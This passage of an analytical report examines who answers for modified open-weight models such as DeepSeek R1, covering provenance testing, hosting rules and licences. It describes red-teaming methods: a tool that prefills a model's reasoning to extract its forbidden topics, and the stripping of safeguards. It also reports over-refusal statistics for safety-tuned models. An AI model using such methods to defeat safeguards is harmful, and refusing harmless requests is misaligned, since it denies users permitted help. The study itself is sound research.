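| R1-Safe (Huawei and Zhejiang University) | Nearly 100% blocked; no figure for R1 | 40% blocked; no figure for R1 | Not published | Loss under 1% |

The ability scores and most of the safety scores are averages over different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

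### Safety lost by accident

All of these teams wanted to change what their models refuse. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but that finding predates reasoning models like R1, and newer evidence only partly supports it.

DeepSeek's own distillation is the best recent natural experiment. Its distilled models were often less safe than the safety-trained "Instruct" models released by Alibaba and Meta. On four safety tests run by Wang and colleagues, the Instruct models gave safe answers 80.7 to 88.0 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's distilled models of the same sizes did so 35.8 to 68.4 percent of the time.

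Zhang and colleagues made nearly the same comparison in Chinese, including a sixth model with 70 billion weights, and found much smaller differences. Accuracy at recognising risky content fell in four of the six models, by up to 9.8 points, and rose in the other two. All six got worse at recognising discrimination, but the average rate of harmful answers fell from 5.58 to 3.13 percent.

DeepSeek's distilled Llama with 8 billion weights scored 7 points better than Meta's Instruct model on CHiSafetyBench but 29 points worse on the tests that Wang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it improved on CHiSafetyBench because distillation exposed it to a lot of Chinese text. If so, a modifier that tests only in its customers' language could see a safety gain while the model got easier to misuse in another language.

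Calling this a loss may not be accurate, because two careful teams disagree about which models DeepSeek started from. Zhang and colleagues list the Instruct models. Wang and colleagues describe the Instruct models as safety-trained versions of the source models, which implies that DeepSeek started from something less finished. If Wang and colleagues are right, the distilled models never had some of the safety training they appear to have lost. A before-and-after test needs to compare a modified model with the model it was actually made from.

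Ding and colleagues treat "safety forgetting" as a common failure when a model is trained further on complex tasks. To counter it, their method builds general ability first and then trains safety and ability together. This fits the 2023 finding and suggests that the order of training matters as well as its content. It also means that once a hospital or a bank fine-tunes RealSafe-R1 on its own documents, the published safety scores can no longer be relied on for the modified model.

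### R1 1776 and what compression did to it

Perplexity, an American AI search company, modified R1 in the opposite direction from Huawei. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 topics that R1 censored and compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It retrained R1 on these prompts to answer factually and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

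A fixed set can only catch refusals that its makers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for others. The tool begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the start of the model's reasoning, with words to the effect that the model remembers the full list of forbidden topics. The model then tends to continue the list. The tool keeps the first ten entries, discards duplicates, and checks each new topic by having the model write six requests about it and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as forbidden. The tool then starts the next round with one of the topics it has found.

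Rager and colleagues first tested the tool on Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, so they knew which topics it should find. It recovered about five-sixths of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 was trained to refuse. Asking a model directly for its forbidden topics worked almost as well on Tulu 3, but failed to uncover the politically sensitive topics in DeepSeek's distilled R1.

They then ran the tool on two copies of the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, one of them compressed by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The uncompressed copy refused none of the politically sensitive topics, but the compressed copy refused ten groups of them, in line with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. This kind of compression roughly halves the memory a model needs, and many deployers use it routinely.

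So at least some of the censorship that Perplexity had trained away came back, and nobody had retrained anything. The likely reason is rounding. Compression replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of some step s:

Q(w) = s × round(w ÷ s).

If fine-tuning changes a weight w by an amount d much smaller than the rounding step s, then w and w + d usually round to the same value. If most weights change this little, the compressed derivative is identical to a compressed copy of the original at most weights. This would explain why compression removes lightly retrained behaviour first, though Rager and colleagues' result doesn't prove that it happened in R1 1776. Compression could also remove refusals that a safety team has added, especially after training as light as RealSafe-R1's.

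Perplexity was running the compressed copy in its own service, so its customers were getting refusals the company had publicly said it had removed. It had tested one set of weights and served another, and outsiders found the difference. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Anyone who compresses a model for their own servers should probably count as a modifier for this purpose and repeat the tests on the compressed copy.

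### The same model on two websites

A model's behaviour also depends on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 hosted by Amazon, along with six other models. The study analysed all eight models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics, 800 answers in total.

Since people disagree about the correct answer to such questions, the audit measures how far each model departs from the rest. One method turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The deviation of model M is then

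D(M) = the average, over all questions, of the distance between M's answer and each of the other models' answers.

The second method has another AI model grade each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. The result is the difference between the model's score and the median score of its peers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum then used statistical tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance.

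R1 deviated significantly in every category by both methods on DeepSeek's service, but not on Amazon's. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, the two services were almost indistinguishable, so the gap isn't due to a general difference in how the two companies run the model. DeepSeek's service filter, which has a standard on local policies, is an obvious possible cause, though the audit cannot separate its effect from other differences between the services. The audit also found that Meta's chatbot was evasive on questions about Meta, while the open-weight version of the same model was not.

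This seems to conflict with earlier work in which Rager and colleagues found political refusals in DeepSeek's weights without using any DeepSeek service, but both results can be true. Rager and colleagues searched a distilled version with 70 billion weights for any refusal they could provoke, while the audit tested whether R1's answers stood out from those of other models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also point out that most of their comparison models were Western, and that a Chinese set might have given a different result.

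Testing the weights of R1-Safe, Huawei's modified model, reveals little about a chatbot built on it if the deployer adds its own filter. Someone who complains that the chatbot refused a request first has to establish whether the refusal came from the weights or from the service around them.

### Who can run these tests

Almost anyone can test a small modified model. A university group with a few graphics cards could download RealSafe-R1, run the 450 XSTest prompts and check the 88.8 percent figure. The audit of R1's two hosts needed even less equipment, because it used only the answers that the services return to any customer.

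Full-sized derivatives are harder for outsiders to test. An outside tester of R1-Safe needs either servers that can run it or a company that offers it online, and testing the online version also measures whatever that company has added. The developers of R1-Safe are therefore best placed to test it.

A modifier's own test results are weak evidence even if everyone involved is honest, because the modifier chooses the prompts, the judge, the original model for comparison, and which results to publish. In the clearest case, China Unicom researchers introduced CHiSafetyBench and then used it to grade models they had retrained. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), their earlier study of R1, explains that the benchmark follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. Their training examples covered areas such as discrimination and infringement, which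 are also categories in the benchmark. Nothing suggests that they trained on the test questions, but a model trained on a benchmark's categories will do better on that benchmark than on one with different categories.

How a paper describes its results also matters. *RealSafe-R1* describes "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs" and gives as its example a model whose full compliance with harmless prompts fell from 90.8 to 56.8 percent. Ding and colleagues write that their main model, built from Alibaba's, shows "no significant drop" in following instructions, although its score fell from 86.3 to 74.9. Later in the paper, they acknowledge a tension between safety and instruction following. Both papers include the numbers, so a reader can disagree with the descriptions.

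Outside testers can make bad choices too. But they don't have a product that depends on the answer, and they tend to test things the maker didn't, as Rager and colleagues did with the compressed copy of R1 1776.

Huawei could let outsiders do some of this work without lending them a server. It said it tested R1 under the same conditions as R1-Safe, so it must already have R1's scores on the plain and disguised requests. If it published those two scores, outsiders could see whether the retraining made the model any harder to trick.

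## Records of origin and the sites that host modified models

To ask a modifier for its test scores, people first have to find out who the modifier is. A model's page may name its parent model, and the hosting site usually keeps a log of who uploaded which file. Statistical tests can also compare the model with its suspected ancestors. These tests don't rely on the uploader's honesty, but they show only which model this one came from, not who changed it.

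### What a model's page states

On Hugging Face, a model's page can carry a "base model" entry, which names the parent model by account and title, as in Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B. The uploader fills it in and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the record of who fine-tuned whose model as "almost entirely on the honor system". It cites a survey by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 percent of the models on the site had no parent listed. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

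An entry in the parent-model field shows only that the uploader claimed that parent. An empty field shows even less, because many uploaders probably don't bother to fill it in, and someone passing off another company's model as their own has a good reason to leave it blank.

Other files on the page can fill the gap. The configuration file, which software reads when it loads the model, often keeps the name of the model that training started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that this parent model was listed only in the README for some models and only in the configuration file for others. When both files listed a parent, they agreed. This suggests that honest uploaders' records are reliable, but a dishonest uploader could edit both files. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) also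 combines several fields to trace lineage, because no single field was complete.

The model card, a free-text description of the model, is often more informative than the model's structured fields. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 models with known parents, most of them fine-tunes, ignoring the base model entry and listing every model name in the card's text in order of appearance. The correct parent was on the list for 54.3 percent of the models and first on the list for 54.2 percent, so a card that names the parent nearly always names it before any other model.

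A method that ignored the cards and used only the network of known relationships between models ranked the right parent first 44 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 means that the right parent always comes first, the cards scored 0.54, the network 0.55 and the two combined 0.83. These figures probably overstate how well the cards work, since such a test needs models whose parent somebody has already documented.

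### Upload history and signatures

The upload history records which account changed which file, and when. Zhejiang University and Huawei's log for R1-Safe shows one later edit, which involved three accounts. One opened the request, another wrote the change, and a third, ascend-robot, accepted it. A log entry like this is good evidence of who made the change if the account clearly belongs to a known organisation, but otherwise it is almost useless.

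The history also shows whether a model has changed since somebody last checked it. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary of a news report. One uploader had published two of them on 14 and 16 November with the malicious code inactive. On 26 November the uploader changed a template in the files, and the code began to run when an application loaded the new version. Someone who inspected one of these models on 20 November and downloaded it again a week later would have received a different file under the same name.

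The account name can be false too. According to headlines Toolradar collected in May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's rankings and distributed password-stealing malware. It had about 200,000 downloads, though the attacker may have inflated that number, and its likes came from automatically generated accounts.

Cryptographic signing guards against this kind of impersonation. The publisher first runs the file F through a hash function H, which turns it into a short string that changes if even one weight changes. The publisher then signs that string with a private key that nobody else has:

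s = Sign(private key, H(F)).

Anyone with the matching public key can check that s is a signature of this exact file and that the holder of the private key made the signature. An impostor could not make a signature that passes under OpenAI's key, but could publish a different key and present it as OpenAI's. The user therefore has to get OpenAI's public key from somewhere other than the model's page.

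A valid signature doesn't show what the signer did to the model, or whether the model is safe. It also stops matching as soon as somebody alters the file, so a deployer who compresses a signed model, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, would have to sign the new file and record the hash of the old one. A chain of such records would let an outsider reliably trace the model's lineage. The R1-Safe repository lists neither a signature nor a hash for its weights.

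*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes proof of training, in which a developer would produce cryptographic evidence that it trained a model by a specific process, such as one that applies a particular safety method. Zhejiang University and Huawei, for example, could in principle prove how they trained a model without publishing their data. But this currently requires too much computation for models with billions of weights, and existing techniques mostly verify simple facts, such as whether the training included certain data.

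The original developer could also hide a watermark in the weights before release. However, Casper and colleagues cite evidence that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning, the usual ways of making a derivative, can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of any provenance technique in the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, including R1, though they note that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

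### Comparing outputs and weights

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test descent by comparing what two models write. They send the suspected parent f and the suspected child g the same T short random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess. They then compare only the first word of each reply:

μ(f, g) = prompts on which f and g give the same first word ÷ T.

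Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the test also measures how often g agrees with a set of control models. If g agrees with f significantly more often than with any control, the test classifies g as derived from f.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 5 to 10 percent of the relationships that the test reported were wrong, and it missed 10 to 20 percent of the real ones. These error rates are low enough for deciding where to look further, but too high for a company to sue on this evidence alone. The test needs no access to the weights, so it works on chatbots available only through a website.

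The models in these experiments had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in R1, so the accuracy may not carry over to models that large. Heavy retraining can also erase the resemblance, and badly chosen controls or similar training data can produce a false one. Nikolić and colleagues mostly assume that the modifier isn't trying to hide anything.

If the weights are public, a tester can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually moves weights very little, and some safety training takes only a few dozen updates, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between two sets of sampled weights a and b:

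cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

In a test of 15 real models against eight possible parents, the tool found all 13 true relationships and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. But the sample is small, so a tool that falsely flagged nearly 3 percent of unrelated pairs, or missed a fifth of true ones, could still have had a perfect run by luck. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a miss, so the tool names a parent only when it estimates the probability at 90 percent or more.

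In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer in each model, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it. Statistical tests like this need someone with the standing to run them and publish the results, and so far they have mostly depended on volunteers.

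Merging is harder to trace than fine-tuning. A modifier can average the weights of several models, so that the result has more than one parent. If x₁ and x₂ are samples from two possible parents, a sample y from the merged model should be roughly

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with α₁ + α₂ = 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir solve for α, the proportions in which the parent models were merged. In one test, they came within 0.011 of the recipe that the merge's maker had published. To decide whether a model is a merge, they score how much a second parent improves the fit. A pure merge scores near 1, a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, and a fine-tune with one parent can reach 0.25 by chance. Their cut-off is 0.30, which leaves little room for error.

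Even an accurate recipe for a merged model may not show who is responsible for its output. If somebody merged RealSafe-R1 with a model whose refusals had been removed, and the merged model gave a user instructions for a weapon, the test might recover a 60/40 mixture but would not show which parent model caused the response.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the new model does not contain the old one's weights. For example, the 7-billion-weight version of RealSafe-R1 descends from an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. A tester who compared its weights with those of R1 and Alibaba's models would trace it to Alibaba and miss DeepSeek's role.

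These methods are better suited to settling a dispute over one model than to policing a whole site. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and thousands of new models may be added each day.

### Two models called DeepSeek-R1-Safe

China Unicom published a retrained, full-sized version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and Huawei and Zhejiang University jointly published another with the same name. DeepSeek made neither, but a user could easily think it did because its own models have names in the same format. China Unicom's DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-Safe, for example, only adds "-Safe" to the name of a DeepSeek model.

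| What to check | China Unicom's model | Huawei and Zhejiang University's model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | UnicomAI on GitHub | ZJUAISafety, in Huawei's ModelZoo |
| Date | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Sister models | Safe versions of six distilled models | None listed |
| Training | Supervised, about 50,000 examples | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
| Software | No Huawei framework named | Huawei's MindSpeed-LLM |

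A user can check a modified model's origin by starting with the account that published it, then looking for a link to that account from somewhere the organisation controls. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give the UnicomAI address in a paper that lists their chinaunicom.cn e-mail addresses. The other model's README is in Huawei's own collection and names both makers. Some licences require modifiers to mark their changes, but two modifiers could still choose the same name for their models.

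If a third person has uploaded a copy elsewhere, the user can hash its files and compare them with the originals. If the hashes match, the copy is identical. A compressed copy would fail this check even if it were genuine, and a weight test wouldn't help much, because it would probably trace both models to R1 without distinguishing between them. To tell them apart, a tester would need samples of both.

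Someone using a chatbot whose operator names only "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" can't check any of this. Comparing the chatbot's replies with those of both models would mean running two models with 671 billion weights each, so in practice the user has to ask the operator, who may not know that two models have that name.

### What hosting sites forbid, and how to complain

A hosting site can act against a model without finding its maker. Hugging Face is the most important such site, with more than 2.9 million models as of July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a European watchdog. Its rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), require users, before uploading, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. The rules also cover content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious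 code". Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account behind it.

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face from the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working, or other) and adds a description, and a public discussion then opens. A public complaint warns later users, but it is unattractive to someone who has found a tool for making fake nude pictures of them. Reports about comments go to the site's moderators instead.

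Intellectual property owners have a more formal process. They can send a takedown notice, the uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and the claimant then has 14 working days to take legal action. An original developer could use this process against a copy that infringes its rights, but not against one that is only dangerous. An uploader who disagrees with a removal can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

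By Bovens's definition, Hugging Face comes closer to being a forum than anyone else who dealt with modified models in the cases so far, because it can impose consequences. It doesn't have to demand an explanation first. (Whether EU law could treat a host as a provider is a separate question.)

The code-hosting site GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks or malware campaigns (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). It allows code that could be used to develop malware because, it says, such code has educational value and benefits security researchers on balance. A tool for removing safeguards can therefore stay on GitHub even if some of its users are criminals.

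### Models with their safeguards removed

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free tool for removing safeguards, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Both figures are Weidmann's own, and the number of downloads is not the number of users.

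Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 of these models in July. That count covers three tags instead of one method, so the difference from NPR's number doesn't measure growth. Either way, these models make up only about 0.2 percent of the site.

Counts like these miss any model whose maker didn't advertise the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead mapped how models were related through fine-tuning, merging, compression and shared datasets, and trained a program on a few labelled examples to recognise uncensored ones. The program identified more than 11,000, nearly twice the number that carried the tags a year later. Some may be misclassified, but the gap suggests that the tags undercount uncensored models.

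Stokel-Walker compared Hugging Face's conduct with its policy, which prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, labelled in its title as for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other stripped models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download only after accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and left the others.

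One explanation is that the removed model's name presented it as designed for attacks, while a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for them. But Stokel-Walker found that models other uploaders had advertised for offensive cybersecurity were still available. If removal depends on the name, an uploader can comply by renaming the model.

People who work with these models disagree about whether hosts should remove them. Weidmann says stripping the safeguards only turns a model into an "answering machine", and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, sees legitimate uses for the models in cybersecurity research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing already modified models to everyone is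 different.

The effect of removing modified models from hosting sites depends on how many people would misuse a ready-made model but wouldn't make their own. The Financial Times needed less than ten minutes and no special hardware to strip the safeguards from a Meta model, which suggests that removals would stop few determined people. The 13 million downloads suggest that most users prefer a ready-made model. Removals would therefore probably reduce casual use a good deal but do much less to hinder serious criminals.

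Vague rules can't fully explain uneven enforcement, because Hugging Face also hosts material that its policy plainly forbids. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that thousands of models of real people, many clearly meant for sexual content, were still up more than a week after another outlet exposed them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described similar files aimed at American politicians, although the policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent".

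A month later, AI Forensics tested nine of the site's top image tools, and seven undressed a woman when plainly asked to. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3 percent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion, and promised that it would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". Taken literally, that includes people who remove safeguards, so the promise does not settle how strictly Nvidia would enforce the site's content policy.

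Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reported in November 2026 that some bloggers had urged people to download the models they care about while they can. The cybersecurity publication Hive Security had stressed that no evidence linked the October removal to Nvidia, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied to one blogger that the site was "not going anywhere". Private copies would survive a removal, but the model's page and upload history might not, which would make it harder to find out who had changed the model.

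## What licences and collaboration agreements settle

DeepSeek may never learn who has modified R1, but all of them received it under the same licence. A licence sets the conditions for copying and changing a model. If a modifier breaks them, the original developer can demand an explanation and in principle sue, so a licence could make the developer a forum in Bovens's sense. How much the developer can demand depends on the conditions, and R1's licence has only one.

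Partners that modify a model together, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did, may also sign a collaboration agreement. It divides the work and its results between them, and outsiders can rarely read it.

### What DeepSeek permitted

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1's code and weights under the MIT licence, a short text written for software, and invited developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" *The MIT License* (Open Source Initiative) lets anyone use, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the material. Its only condition is that copies, or substantial portions of them, include the copyright notice and the licence text.

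The MIT licence on R1 let Huawei and Zhejiang University retrain the model to change what it refuses without getting DeepSeek's permission, telling DeepSeek, describing the change or marking the files. The same terms covered Perplexity when it trained R1 to answer questions it had refused, and they would cover someone who removed every refusal. The licence does not mention product names, so any objection to the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe would have to rest on trademark law or something similar.

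DeepSeek had used stricter terms before. Its licence FAQ describes an MIT licence for its code and a separate licence for its models, adapted from OpenRAIL. OpenRAIL licences allow modification but list forbidden uses, and modifiers must pass the list on. The copy of DeepSeek's version in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, also counts a distilled model as a derivative. If DeepSeek had kept this licence for R1, Huawei would have had to attach the list to R1-Safe, and anyone who trained a small model to imitate R1 would have had to attach it to that model.

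### Licences with rules about safety

Many open-weight models use another software licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*. It is as permissive as MIT about what a modifier may change, but it requires modified files to carry "prominent notices" that the modifier changed them. The notices don't have to describe the changes. Fine-tuning alters nearly every weight, so a user can learn from the notices that the model isn't the original, but very little about its refusals.

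Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows modification but makes the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. The policy forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A Llama model modified in the same way as R1-Safe would probably comply, since the changes add refusals, but removing a Llama model's refusals would break the licence.

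Nvidia's model licence once had the strictest rule. The April 2025 version automatically ended a modifier's rights if they disabled a safety guardrail or made it less effective. By October, Nvidia had added an exception for modifiers who replaced the guardrail with a substantially similar one. The new licence it published in April 2026 has no guardrail clause (Nvidia, 2026).

| Licence | May a modifier change safety training? | Must it mark the change? | Use of the original name | What it must pass on | Liability |
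|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (used for R1) | Yes, in any direction | No | Not covered | Copyright notice, licence text | "As is"; none accepted |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes, in any direction | Yes | Only to describe origin | Licence text, notices | "As is"; none accepted |
| Llama 4 | Yes, but it may not intentionally remove safety measures | No, but it must display "Built with Llama" | Must begin the new model's name | Licence text, which includes the use policy | "As is"; modifier covers outsiders' claims against Meta |
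| Nvidia, October 2025 | Yes, but it must replace any guardrail it weakens | No | Only to describe origin | Licence text, with copies of the original model | "As is"; modifier covers outsiders' claims against Nvidia |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | Yes, in any direction | No | Only to describe origin | Licence text, notices | "As is"; modifier covers outsiders' claims against Nvidia |

Meta's rule depends on intent, unlike Nvidia's old one. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its own records and accidentally weakened its refusals, it would not violate the Llama policy, but under Nvidia's 2025 terms it could have lost its right to use the model without noticing. Nvidia's rule was harsh, but it would have given modifiers a reason to test refusals after every change, including changes unrelated to safety.

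Meta's naming rule helps users see where a model came from, but it also puts Meta's brand on changes that Meta had no part in. Modifiers don't always follow it. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same rule, and if it also applied to the Llama version that DeepSeek distilled R1 into, the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B breaks it by not starting with "Llama".

In May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. It also announced that Nvidia would adopt the licence for future releases in four model families. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released that August, uses it. OpenMDW has no list of forbidden uses, and people who pass a model on generally only have to keep the licence and notices.

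Nvidia's change fits a wider trend. Aicentral's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that permissive licences have become the default among the six major developers of open-weight models, and that only Llama still has a custom licence. Customers' lawyers are probably part of the reason. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says that unfamiliar, restrictive and badly drafted licences create legal risks that real open-source licences don't.

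A developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards can at least argue that a copy without them infringes its rights, and so use Hugging Face's takedown process. DeepSeek can't make that argument about R1 because R1's licence has no such restriction.

### Why a disclaimer doesn't bind a stranger

All the licences in the table offer the model "as is", so the developer doesn't promise it will work and accepts no liability if it doesn't. This is reasonable for a modifier, which got the model free and accepted those terms. If a hidden flaw in R1 had made R1-Safe unusable, Huawei would have had little chance of recovering its costs from DeepSeek.

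Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on a modified model and tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The patient never downloaded the model or saw a licence. A contract generally binds only its parties, so an agreement between DeepSeek and Huawei can't remove the patient's rights, even though the MIT text rules out liability for "any claim". Nvidia's wording is more exact because it excludes liability "to You", meaning the licensee. Liability law would determine whether the patient's claim succeeds.

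Meta and Nvidia protect themselves against such claims with an indemnity, a promise by the modifier to cover the developer if an outsider sues over the modifier's use or distribution of the model. The patient can still sue Meta, but Meta can then recover the money from the modifier. This works only if Meta can find the modifier and the modifier can pay, so an indemnity from an anonymous uploader is no use. The MIT licence has no indemnity, so if the patient sued DeepSeek over R1-Safe's output, DeepSeek would need some other legal ground to make Huawei contribute.

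### How often modifiers keep the terms

People who modify models often ignore the original licences. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) used automatic rules to check 908,449 related models on Hugging Face, and found that 13.2 percent lacked restrictive terms that applied to a model they were derived from. In 8.05 percent of fine-tuning relationships, the modifier had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and used private data to fine-tune a model assume they have the right to license the result.

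More often, the licence is dropped. About 10 percent of parent models had no licence listed, compared with 26 percent of the models fine-tuned from them. Among adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, 56.7 percent had no licence listed, compared with 4.5 percent of their parents. Merged models have the most complicated histories. One Llama merge's page lists three parents, but the model has 19 ancestors. One of them prohibits commercial use, and a company that checked only the page could miss that restriction.

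These results rely on what uploaders declared, so they show likely breaches rather than legally established ones. They also leave out undeclared parent models, so the real number of dropped licences is hard to estimate.

People follow licence terms even less often when they build software around a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into about 136,000 software projects and judged that 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Only 0.4 percent of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, kept that kind of licence.

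The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how the audit treats AI-specific licences. A compatibility table published by the EU, which wasn't designed for such licences, flagged only 3.2 percent of the links. The audit found projects by searching for code that loads a model, but a project whose code downloads Llama from Hugging Face to the user's computer may not be distributing Llama itself, and so may not have to include the licence. The true rate of breaches could be well below a third.

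Modifiers don't reliably meet even MIT's single condition. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with MIT or similarly permissive licences. Only 3.2 percent included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven did. This is probably because Hugging Face displays the licence as a label, and uploaders pick one without adding the file. A later modifier can't preserve a missing notice, and MIT requires nothing else that would connect a derivative to its original developer.

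R1-Safe, whose README lacks a licence, may be another example. Unless the weights on ModelScope include DeepSeek's notice, Huawei and the university have not met DeepSeek's only requirement. Users also can't tell from the README what terms apply to the changes the two partners made.

None of these audits measures whether modifiers obey bans on removing safeguards. The best evidence on compliance is the thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who removes a Llama model's safeguards, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to identify them, and people who already have copies could keep sharing the model.

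Courts have enforced open-source licences for ordinary software. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues cite the American case Jacobsen v. Katzer, in which the court treated licence conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 French appeal court ruling that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. Both cases concerned code, which copyright clearly protects, but copyright may not protect model weights. Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data", with no copyrightable works in it. If he is right, a licence for weights that relies on copyright alone may be unenforceable.

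Contract law offers another route. Under Meta's terms, anyone who uses Llama is considered to have agreed to them. But the same 2026 audit cites legal scholars who think many such terms are fragile. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders not to rely on licence labels, and to add contractual terms or make people request access before they download. Access requests give the developer a list of names, but they don't cover someone who gets the files from a friend.

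### What universities and companies agree with each other

A licence doesn't specify which partner in a joint project does what. Universities and companies usually settle that by contract, and several public bodies publish templates. In Britain, universities, companies and professional organisations developed the Lambert toolkit. The government's *Lambert Toolkit* page lists seven model agreements as optional starting points for negotiation.

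According to the guidance in *University and business collaboration agreements*, the seven model agreements have the same or similar terms wherever possible, except on who owns the results, who may exploit them, and who may use them for research. In Agreement 5, meant for contract research, the company owns the results and the university can't publish without the company's permission. In others, staff and students may publish.

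This choice can affect safety. Suppose a doctoral student working on a model like R1-Safe finds a role-play prompt that defeats it every time. Under an agreement that protects academic publication, the student could probably warn people. Under Agreement 5, the company could keep the finding private if it counted as a project result. None of the seven covers joint ownership, which would be natural for a model with two named makers, though one of the toolkit's consortium agreements has sample clauses for it.

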